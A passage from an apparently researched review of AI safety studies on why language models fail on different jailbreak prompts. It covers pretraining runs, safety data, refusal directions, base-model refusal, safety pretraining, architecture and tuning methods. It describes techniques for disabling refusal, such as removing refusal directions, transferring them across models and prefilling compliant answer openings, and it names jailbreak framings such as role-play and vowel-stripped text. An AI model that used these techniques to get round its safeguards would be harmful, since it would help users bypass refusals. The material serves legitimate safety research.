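Small differences can easily change which template ranks first, so the researchers also compared templates in pairs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the twin 2.2% of the time and on a model from another pretraining run 25.3% of the time. Leads of more than 20 points reversed between runs 8.9% of the time. If a paper reports that one attack is 15 points stronger than another on a single model, the difference may be specific to that model's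 pretraining run.

Testing one model from each of two corpora can also give the wrong answer about which corpus produces safer models. Chang and colleagues simulated this comparison for every pair of corpora, taking the average of all six models per corpus as the right answer. The single models ranked the two corpora wrongly 23.4% of the time, and still did so 14.8% of the time when the corpora differed by at least two points.

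One model's mean vulnerability typically differs from the average for its corpus by 3.4 points, about as much as the corpora differ from each other. Testing one model from each of three pretraining runs reduces this error to 2.0 points. Fine-tuning the same base model four times only reduces it to 2.9 points, because all four models share whatever is peculiar to that base model's pretraining run. Reducing the error to one point would take about 12 pretraining runs.

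The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers used one twin from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the corpus was much harder. When a model came from a run that was not among the references, the researchers identified the right corpus 48% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

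A developer can make use of differences between runs by giving each prompt to two models and refusing if either one refuses. Such a pair blocks more jailbreaks when the two models have different weaknesses. Pairs from two pretraining runs on the same corpus reduced the number of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as twins did, with no measurable increase in over-refusal. Chang and colleagues had predicted a factor of 1.5. The method also requires paying for a second pretraining run.

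### Changing the safety data

Twins were trained on exactly the same safety examples in a different order. The correlation of 0.984 between them therefore shows that the order has little effect on where a model fails, but not how much the content of the examples matters.

To test the effect of the safety data's content, Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public sources: PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, HH-RLHF and two collections released by Nvidia. Both sets contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. They left the other SFT examples and the DPO stage unchanged.

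The effect of the pretraining run reappeared with the new safety data. Agreement was 0.178 higher between twins than between models from different runs. The same base models had a gap of 0.175 when trained on Tülu 3's data, so the differences between runs are not specific to one safety dataset.

The researchers then compared models across the two datasets, which is the more important test for anyone who reuses safety data. They predicted beforehand that two models from the same base model but with different safety data would still agree more closely than two models from different runs with the same safety data. The table gives the results for the main corpus.

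| Pair of models | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different runs, both with Tülu 3's safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same base model, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The prediction failed. Changing the safety data altered a base model's failure profile far more than changing the pretraining run had, so Chang and colleagues limit their claim about runs to models with the same safety tuning. On these prompts, safety data had the largest effect on where a model failed, followed by the pretraining run and then the pretraining data.

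Nearly all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts. Tülu 3's safety data include about 50,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement data include none, so only one group of models was trained on disguises of that kind. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, models with the same base model but different safety data agreed at 0.821, slightly more than models from different runs with the same data. Safety data may therefore change a model's weaknesses mainly for the kinds of attack they cover, and leave many run-specific weaknesses to other attacks unchanged. However, the researchers split the prompts by source after seeing the results, and the comparison covers only three base models and one replacement dataset.

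Safety data also had a large effect on mean vulnerability. With the replacement data, it fell from 49% to 25% on the main corpus by the judge's count, and by 14 and 16 points on two other corpora. With Tülu 3's data, the averages for all 25 corpora ranged from 46% to 66%. Chang and colleagues had expected the models to become more vulnerable, since they had lost their WildJailbreak training. The comparison covers only harmful prompts, so the models may have become better at recognizing disguised requests or merely more reluctant to answer anything.

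This matters for developers who build on the same released base model. If one group fine-tunes it and publishes a list of failures, the list is an excellent guide for another group that uses the same safety data in a different order, but groups rarely do that. If the second group uses different safety data, the shared base model is a much weaker guarantee that its model will fail in the same ways, and the list may include attacks that its data already protect against.

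None of the 150 models were trained on prompts selected because another model had failed on them, so the study can't show how much of the benefit of such a dataset would carry over to a new run. A preliminary result from outside safety research gives some reason to think that the best training data can depend on the run. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers and changed their stated favourite animals by excluding selected numbers from the training signal. The numbers that worked best varied even between models with the same training recipe but different seeds or data orders.

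### The judge, the size of the models and their architecture

The 150 models had an average mean vulnerability of 52.8% when WildGuard judged their answers. Two of the paper's authors labelled a sample of the answers by hand and found that WildGuard had caught almost every real failure but had also counted many refusals as failures. Their adjusted estimate is 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%. The absolute failure rates in the study, including those for the replacement safety data, are therefore unreliable.

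An error that inflates every rate by the same proportion leaves the correlations alone. A more serious concern is that twins often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both. To check this, the two authors labelled another 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each answer. By their labels, twins agreed more closely than different runs by 0.156; by the judge's labels on the same answers, the difference was 0.203. (Neither figure is corrected for sampling noise.)

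The effect of the run is real in these models, but its size is uncertain. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, and the data don't rule out that the judge doubled the true difference. The results with Qwen3Guard as the judge are somewhat reassuring, because the effect of the run was 0.145 across all 150 models, still more than five times the effect of the corpus.

The models are also much smaller than those most people use. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one corpus with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. The effect of the run was 0.204 and 0.211 respectively, compared with 0.171 at 1B. They had predicted a steady decline with size, which would have suggested that large models from different runs converge, but the results for the two smaller sizes were too close to separate. With Qwen3Guard, the effect grew with size, from 0.112 to 0.147.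 These results show no clear trend that could be extended to a model a hundred times larger.

Runs of larger models could be either more or less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that larger and more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, which would make runs more alike. But a large model refuses most jailbreaks, and the few that still succeed may be the odd pairings of request and disguise on which runs differ most. Testing this would take a lot of compute, since one 7-billion-parameter run in an earlier study took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

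All the 1B models have the same architecture, so the study can't estimate how much architecture matters. It also can't show that the pretraining run is the main reason models from different developers fail on different prompts. Released models may differ more than the models in the study. The Allen Institute's own OLMo 2 1B, which went through almost the same SFT and DPO, had an average correlation of only 0.636 with the 150 models, and 0.671 with those pretrained on the corpus that makes up most of OLMo 2's pretraining data. Both are well below the 0.779 for models within the study pretrained on different corpora, but OLMo 2 differs from the study's models in too many ways to identify the cause.

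### How refusal differs inside the models

Models from two pretraining runs could fail on different prompts because they refuse through different internal mechanisms, or because the same mechanism responds to different prompts. To find out which, Chang and colleagues examined the internal representations of twelve models from three runs on one corpus.

Following a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, the researchers gave each model 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions and recorded the numbers that represent the text at one layer. They subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction. A new prompt's score is its position along this direction, and prompts with higher scores tend to be refused more often. When the researchers altered the twelve models so that each could no longer add anything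 to its internal numbers along its refusal direction, the models mostly stopped refusing, and the share of plain harmful requests they answered rose from 26% to 94%.

The refusal directions of twins were almost the same, whereas those of different runs were at right angles. This difference alone is weak evidence that the runs refuse differently, because each model has its own internal coordinates. The researchers therefore computed a rotation that aligned two runs' representations of the same instructions. After the rotation, removing the direction borrowed from another run was on average 90% as effective at stopping refusals as removing the model's own. Without the rotation, removing the borrowed direction had almost no effect. The runs appear to refuse in broadly similar ways, though a borrowed direction could work without exactly matching the model's own.

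The next experiment tested whether the scores explain where the runs fail. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers took the score from a model of one run and imposed it on a model of another run, along the second model's own direction, while that model generated its answer. Over twelve such transfers, the agreement between the two models' profiles moved 49% of the way from the usual level for two runs to the level for twins. As a control, the researchers assigned the same scores to the wrong prompts, which made the two profiles less alike than before.

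One number per prompt, roughly how strongly the model registers the prompt as something to refuse, therefore accounts for about half of the difference between these runs. The rest is unexplained, and the experiment covers only one corpus and one layer of 1B models. In practice, a safety dataset would need to raise this number for the prompts where a particular run has it too low, but it wouldn't need to teach each run a new way of refusing.

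Chang and colleagues also tried to predict, from measurements of the base models alone, how each run's profile would differ from the others after safety tuning. The predictions fell below the thresholds they had set in advance and were statistically indistinguishable from having no predictive power. Twins agree so closely that much of what later distinguishes a model's profile must already be present in its base model, but these measurements did not detect it before the model had learned to refuse.

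## What a model has learned about refusal before safety tuning

Two chat models built on the same base model have nearly the same weaknesses, so pretraining must leave something behind that safety fine-tuning builds on. The obvious suspect is the text. When a chat model answers a harmful request, it is tempting to conclude that the weakness was already in the corpus. That argument needs four premises:

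1. The corpus taught the model enough to answer the harmful request.
2. The corpus also shaped how readily the model recognizes such requests as harmful and how readily it refuses them.
3. Safety tuning leaves these habits partly in place.
4. Another model pretrained on the same corpus would therefore have the same weakness.

None of these implies the next. For example, a model may have learned a lot about locks from its pretraining corpus but everything it knows about refusing from safety tuning.

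### Knowing, recognizing and refusing

In the earlier example, a user asks how to open a neighbour's back door without leaving a mark. A model trained on no text about locks can't give a useful answer, whether or not it refuses. A model trained on plenty of text about locks may still not recognize that the question is about burglary. Even if it does, it may answer anyway, because answers follow questions in most of its training text.

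A model probably learns each of these from a different kind of text. Manuals and forums supply the knowledge. News reports, court judgments and novels show which acts people treat as wrong. Refusals appear in dialogues and, since late 2022, in the chatbot transcripts people post online.

"I don't know how to do that" and "I won't do that" are easy to confuse because both withhold the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched prompts to compare the two inside language models and found that they shared a main direction in the models' internal representations. However, representations taken from safety refusals carried over to refusals for lack of knowledge more readily than the other way around.

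Filtering dangerous text out of the corpus acts mainly on knowledge. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) among the studies that build safety into a model by filtering or rewriting its pretraining corpus. If a filter works, the model has little dangerous information to provide even when it fails to refuse, so its ASR can fall while its non-refusal rate stays the same. The protection lasts only until a user pastes the missing information into the prompt. Filtering can also backfire, since a model that has never read about a kind of harm may not recognize a request for it. Successful filtering therefore supports only the premise about knowledge, not the claim that the model learned from the corpus when to refuse.

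### Base models that refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but reports that they do distinguish them from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues gave the same harmful and harmless instructions to several chat models and their base models, then measured how closely each model's internal representations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. The base models' representations aligned with that direction on harmful instructions, much as the chat models' did, but not on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety tuning attaches refusal to a signal that already exists in the base model.

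Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, showed that base models also refuse some harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. When the researchers added the refusal direction to the base models' internal representations, the base models refused more than 88% of the requests.

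Two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may well contain ChatGPT's refusals. The way developers prepare this data could also teach refusal. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, so a "base model" of this kind has already had some training as an assistant.

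The third model, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text collected before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but unlike the other two models, it did so in short, blunt replies. When the researchers strengthened its own refusal direction, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing the refusal direction nearly stopped refusals in the two newer base models but not in LLaMA 1, which suggests that tuning changed more in this model. LLaMA 1 is only one model, though, and weaker than the others, so its age may not explain the difference.

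A follow-up check tested Pythia 12B, an open model pretrained on an older public corpus. It refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and all of them when an introduction described a helpful and polite assistant, although it also claimed incompetence in many of these refusals. A base model continues text, and in its training text, polite assistants refuse harmful requests more often than criminals' henchmen do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role.

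Whether a base model refuses a request can depend on small details in how its answer begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first words of the answer and let the base version of Olmo 3 7B continue. They used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones. After an apologetic opening, the model tended to refuse both kinds, including a question about how to stop a computer program. After a casual opening that signalled agreement, it gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe prompts. The rate was 0.2% after a third opening, which differed from the casual one only in spacing and punctuation but matched the way worked reasoning often begins in the model's training data.

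The same researchers showed that training text can create such associations. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of the data used late in Olmo 3's pretraining and trained the model again. When they made its answers open with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of math problems, compared with 2.4% for a version trained on the unedited text. They didn't edit the data in this way for refusal, where the evidence is only that the model's internal representations moved closer to those for refusal text in its training data after the apologetic opening.

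These experiments support the second premise fairly well. A base model can recognize many harmful requests and will refuse some of them, but it will also comply if the answer starts like text in which people comply. However, the experiments cover only the model before safety tuning, and a weakness in the finished chat model comes from the corpus only if it survives that tuning.

### What tuning builds and what it reuses

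Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the directions in Olmo 3 7B's internal space that separate moral from neutral text through pretraining and tuning. These directions settled early. Their cosine similarity to their final pretrained form (1 if identical, close to 0 if unrelated) was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly moved them.

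Refusal developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction for the base model and another for the tuned model, and their similarity was only 0.155. Unrelated directions with the same statistics would rarely exceed 0.07, so the base model had a faint forerunner of the later refusal direction. But this forerunner didn't grow closer to the later direction over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, where the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

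*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether the base model's refusal direction has an effect in the tuned model, since a low similarity doesn't rule that out. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction stopped its refusals, but removing the base model's didn't. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, also points to tuning as a source of the direction. In a case study of the tuned OLMo 2 1B, Labunets computed how training on the first word of a refusal shifts the model's internal representations, and the shift partly lined up with the refusal direction.

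This seems to conflict with the idea that tuning only strengthens what the base model already has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal representations into many simpler features, on base models alone. It described the chat versions almost as well, with a loss of 7 to 9%. The chat models apparently still used the base models' features, but tuning had changed when each one became active.

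In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's refusal direction was rebuilt from the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions in that model. Removing the rebuilt direction cut the chat model's share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When the direction was rebuilt from the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the base model, removing it cut the share only to about 70%. The two sets had five features in common.

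So at least some parts of refusal exist before tuning, but tuning determines which ones respond to a harmful request. The rebuilt direction was only a rough copy, with a cosine of 0.51 to the real one. About three quarters of the real direction (1 − 0.51²) lies outside those 64 features, and tuning could have added some of that.

For the third premise, this means that safety tuning can teach a model to refuse prompts that the base model would have answered, rather than only inheriting the base model's refusals. Whether it does so for a particular kind of prompt depends on the safety data and on what the model can already recognize. The internal measurements can't show how much of a weakness survives, so researchers have also changed the corpus and observed how the model behaved after tuning.

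### A corpus rewritten for safety

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote a large part of the corpus for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had a Qwen model and a small classifier each score web pages for risk from 0 to 5, then used the higher score so that they would miss few dangerous pages.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote risky pages to explain the danger or the history behind the material. The researchers chose this over deletion to avoid gaps in the model's knowledge. The rewritten text used twelve styles, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and totaled about 100 billion tokens. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

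The worst pages, with scores of 4 or 5, became refusal dialogues. In each, a user asks for something harmful, and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations to vary the dialogues. Finally, Llama turned the dialogues into educational articles with a moral lesson, so that the same principles would appear outside conversations.

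Much of this material is effectively safety fine-tuning data. A refusal dialogue pairs a harmful request with a model-written refusal, just like a record in an SFT dataset. SafeLM therefore shows what happens when a developer adds refusals and explanations of harm to pretraining data, but it provides less evidence about what models learn from ordinary web text.

Maini and colleagues report that their methods reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 8.4%. Shang and colleagues ran a harder test, which was whether the safety lasts after further training. They compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. They gave both models the same safety tuning, which included WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and measured the average ASR on four public tests. Both did reasonably well. They then trained both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with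 no harmful content.

After the mathematics training, SmolLM2's ASR rose by 11.58 points, while SafeLM largely kept its safety. This is good evidence for the third premise. The two models had the same safety tuning and looked similarly safe after it, so the later difference must come from pretraining.

SafeLM was also a much weaker model. It averaged 27.42% on three tests of general ability (GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests where guessing alone earns 20 to 25%). SmolLM2 scored substantially higher. Maini and colleagues had reported no loss on standard benchmarks, so the two studies' results conflict on whether SafeLM's training reduces general ability.

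SafeLM's weaker capability also matters for the safety result, because a model that understands less may give fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful. It may also have learned less from the mathematics problems and so changed less. Shang and colleagues also tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to more capable models, which avoids some of the loss in capability. SafeLM and SmolLM2 each come from a single pretraining run, so part of the difference between them could be chance.

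### The last one per cent of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took one partly pretrained copy of OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, and only this last portion differed. The six datasets were general web text, web text with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of how AI systems should behave, and safety text.

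The safety text in the pretraining data contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Its sources included BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which are public fine-tuning datasets built around other models.

All six branches then went through identical SFT, with the same refusal examples, and behaved almost alike afterwards. The web and safety branches differed by about one point in refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety branch was not ahead on any of them.

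The difference appeared in the next stage, when Lu and colleagues trained every branch on 60,000 general preference pairs with DPO. These pairs reward helpfulness, and like the preference data in Tülu 3, they made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the web branch and 24.0 points for the safety branch. On one of these tests, it fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively.

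Reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, had the same effect. Both branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. The safety branch was therefore not more robust simply because it had learned less, which remains a possible explanation for SafeLM.

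Protection depended on what the last portion contained. Mathematics and the other web text gave none, and the educational text gave some on two of the three tests. The discussions of AI behaviour had no consistent effect, even though they contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so copying refusal phrases is unlikely to explain the protection. Training on text about harmful requests and what is wrong with answering them may have mattered more.

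The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained one branch on filtered web text followed by safety text, and another on the same text in reverse order. On the three tests, refusal fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the branch trained on safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the branch trained on it first. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text had undone most of the benefit.

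This is evidence against a simple version of the corpus argument. Both branches were trained on the same text, so how well a model's refusals last depends on the order of that text as well as its contents.

The effect may be small in practice. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a wide margin of error. After 4 trillion tokens, which is closer to the length of a modern pretraining run, the protection was about 0.5 points. The result might still matter to developers who reserve a larger share of pretraining for selected data at the end.

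It is also unclear how much safer the protected model was. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a judge that checked the answers for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the safety and web branches. The text preserved a general readiness to refuse, with little sign of better judgement about when to do so. Lu and colleagues repeated the tuning three times for each main branch but not the final stretch of pretraining, so they can't say exactly how much of the gap is due to chance. Pythia 1B showed the same contrast, with losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points, which makes pure chance less likely, although its two branches started from different refusal rates.

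Two models can pass the same safety tests after SFT and still lose very different amounts of refusal when trained on the same borrowed preference pairs. This is a practical problem for anyone who reuses preference data, because testing the models before preference training won't show which one is fragile.

### From one model's weakness to the corpus's

None of these experiments tests the fourth premise, that models pretrained on the same corpus share their weaknesses. Shang et al. and Lu et al. compared only average rates, while Kissane et al. and Galichin et al. studied each model separately.

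Chang and colleagues tested this hypothesis and found only partial support for it. Models trained on different corpora shared nearly as many failures as models trained on the same one, although the corpus seemed to affect how often a model failed. A high failure rate may therefore reflect the corpus, but a particular jailbreak prompt that works on one model is weak evidence about the text that model was trained on.

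But their 25 corpora were general text collections, and a corpus rewritten as thoroughly as SafeLM's might have a clearer effect on which prompts a model fails on. To test this, someone would have to pretrain several models on SafeLM's corpus and several on an ordinary one, give them all the same safety tuning, and compare their failures prompt by prompt.

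## The effect of architecture and of the tuning method

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B are about the same size but tend to be vulnerable to different kinds of jailbreak prompt. One possible reason is their architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers and connections whose numerical weights are set during training. But the two companies also used different pretraining corpora, tuning methods and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the pieces a model reads. Even the tokenizer could affect safety, because one might split a word with its vowels removed into familiar pieces and another might split it into single letters.

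A clean test would change only the architecture. Researchers would pretrain two designs of similar size on the same corpus, in the same order and with the same tokenizer, then give both the same safety fine-tuning. They would need several pretraining runs of each design, because separate runs of a single design already fail on different prompts. If architecture has an effect, vulnerability profiles should correlate less between designs than between runs of the same design. Three runs each of two 1-billion-parameter designs would take about 4,500 GPU hours at the rate for the models that Chang and colleagues studied. The test would still have a weakness, because training settings that suit one design may suit another badly.

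Comparing tuning methods takes fewer resources than comparing architectures because researchers can tune one base model in several ways. But it is hard to give each method the same data, since preference training needs rejected answers and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't.

### Thirty-two released models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families on five public safety tests. The models had between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. The paper ranked them by attack success rate (ASR) under the most effective of several added attacks. The safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3.

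The three safest individual models all use a mixture of experts, an architecture in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. However, all three can reason before they answer, and two come from OpenAI. Some models without a mixture of experts, such as Gemma 3 12B, were safer than much larger models that use the architecture. Li and colleagues call its effect unclear because the developers' safety data and tuning aren't comparable.

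Model size had no consistent effect on safety either. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama models were less safe. These are correlations among a few released models per family, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

Comparisons between models with the same architecture are more informative. Alibaba made an instruction-following version and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next from the same base model, and the two differed considerably in safety. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on reasoning written by its R1 model, and the success rate of an attack that adds text to the end of the prompt rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one test.

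Even a single set of weights can give very different safety results depending on whether the model reasons before answering. On a test that includes many jailbreak techniques, Qwen3-32B's responses were unsafe 7.0% of the time when it answered directly and 21.9% when it reasoned first. The 21.9% includes responses with unsafe reasoning but a safe final answer. The final answers alone were unsafe 13.3% of the time.

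So the ASR can change by 50 points while the architecture stays the same. Architecture may still matter, but a gap that large between two model families is no evidence that it does.

### A common refusal mechanism

Early evidence suggested that model families with different architectures refuse through the same mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, a single direction in the model's internal representations largely controlled whether it refused, though the direction differed from model to model.

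Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found more structure in refusal, as they report in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They sorted refusals into eleven categories. Some involved harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involved requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. They computed a direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

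Five of the categories covered harmful or inappropriate content, and the similarities between their directions ranged from 0.65 to 0.92. The similarity between the directions for general safety refusals and incomplete requests was 0.13. A single direction therefore approximates refusals of harmful requests reasonably well, but it is a poor approximation for the full range of ways a model declines to answer.

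Strengthening almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues tested only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the general safety direction affected them differently. On a test where each model had refused half of the harmful requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell to 11% and Llama's to 38%. The researchers suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal, which could come from its architecture or from Meta's tuning. The difference could also arise because the researchers intervened at a different layer in each model.

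### Refusal without attention

Gemma and Llama are both transformers, so they share much of their architecture. A transformer uses attention to look back directly at earlier words as it processes each new one. Some other designs instead keep a running summary of the text and update it word by word.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether the refusal direction exists in both transformers and models that use a running summary. It compared the transformers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the running-summary models Falcon-Mamba 7B and RWKV-6. It also tested Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with a running summary.

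The researchers used a rotation to align the internal representations of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, as Chang and colleagues did for separate pretraining runs. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it can do little to create a match where none exists. They used the rotation to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, then removed the mapped direction there. Falcon-Mamba's ASR rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as high as when they removed its own refusal direction (41.5%). Removing a random direction left the ASR at 9.0%.

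The evidence was weaker for RWKV-6. Removing Llama's direction raised the ASR from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it, to 32.3%. In Zamba2, the effect was large in the parts that use a running summary and small in the parts that use attention.

The researchers found a usable direction in a different place in each architecture. In a transformer, they could estimate it from the output of attention, and in Falcon-Mamba, from the output of the block that updates the summary.

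These models came from different developers, so any difference between them could have had many causes, but a similarity is easier to interpret. The refusal direction carried over despite differences in architecture, corpus and tuning, so this form of refusal doesn't depend on attention. The models may have converged on it because they learned from similar web text and examples of refusal.

### Why a common mechanism doesn't produce common failures

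Chang and colleagues found that separate runs of one architecture fail on different prompts partly because they score the same prompt differently along their refusal directions. Suppose two models both refuse any prompt that scores above 5. A request disguised as role-play scores 3 in model A and 7 in model B, while the same request disguised as research scores 7 in A and 3 in B. Model A then answers only the role-play version and model B answers only the research version, although both refuse in the same way.

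Bosco and Srinivasan's results also show that a shared mechanism such as attention reveals little about whether models fail in the same way. An attack that dictates how the answer should begin succeeded 98% of the time on both Mistral, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention. It succeeded only 25% of the time on Llama, which is also a transformer.

The models also needed different remedies. For role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba, strengthening the refusal direction lowered the ASR from 81.5% to 30.0%. Also suppressing a second direction, linked to the persona the model had adopted, lowered it to 17.5%. This combination failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, in a different way on each.

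### Three tuning methods on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B from their base versions, using three methods on each. One was ordinary SFT. Another was SFT with added reasoning, in which the training answers begin with an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why the request is safe or harmful. The last was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT with preference training:

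loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ × log σ(Δ)

Here Δ measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the preference part of the loss. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more probable, both on its own and relative to the rejected one. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model.

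The table gives the ASR on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts.

| Base model and method | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
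| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The tuning method appears to matter more than the base model. On WildJailbreak, the average attack success rate was 42.4% for SFT and 14.7% for ORPO, a difference of almost 28 points. The averages for the three base models differed by less than 10 points.

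But ORPO was also trained on different data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, nearly three times as many. Some or all of ORPO's advantage could come from the extra safety data.

The two kinds of SFT used the same prompts, so comparing them is fairer. Adding reasoning cut the average ASR from 24.2% to 6.3% on StrongREJECT, but only from 42.4% to 40.2% on WildJailbreak. It also reduced over-refusal in all three models.

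### Which components carry refusal

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. The researchers ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model shifted from refusing to complying. An effect of 1 means a complete shift. Components with a positive effect support refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

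In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods. After ORPO, for example, the strongest MLP had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the strongest attention head.

In Llama, the most important component depended on the tuning method. After SFT, it was an attention head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, it was an MLP in the last layer, with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

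In every model, the refusal directions produced by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by SFT with reasoning. How refusal works internally therefore seems to depend on both the base model and the tuning method.

It is less clear whether these differences explain the models' failures. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model that relies on attention heads for refusal is vulnerable to role-play and similar framings, while one that relies on MLPs is vulnerable to encoded text, such as words without vowels. After SFT, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time on Llama. Qwen resisted such framings better but was more vulnerable to encoded requests. But Gemma doesn't fit this explanation. Its heads and MLPs contributed about equally to refusal, yet after SFT it was about as vulnerable to these framings as Llama.

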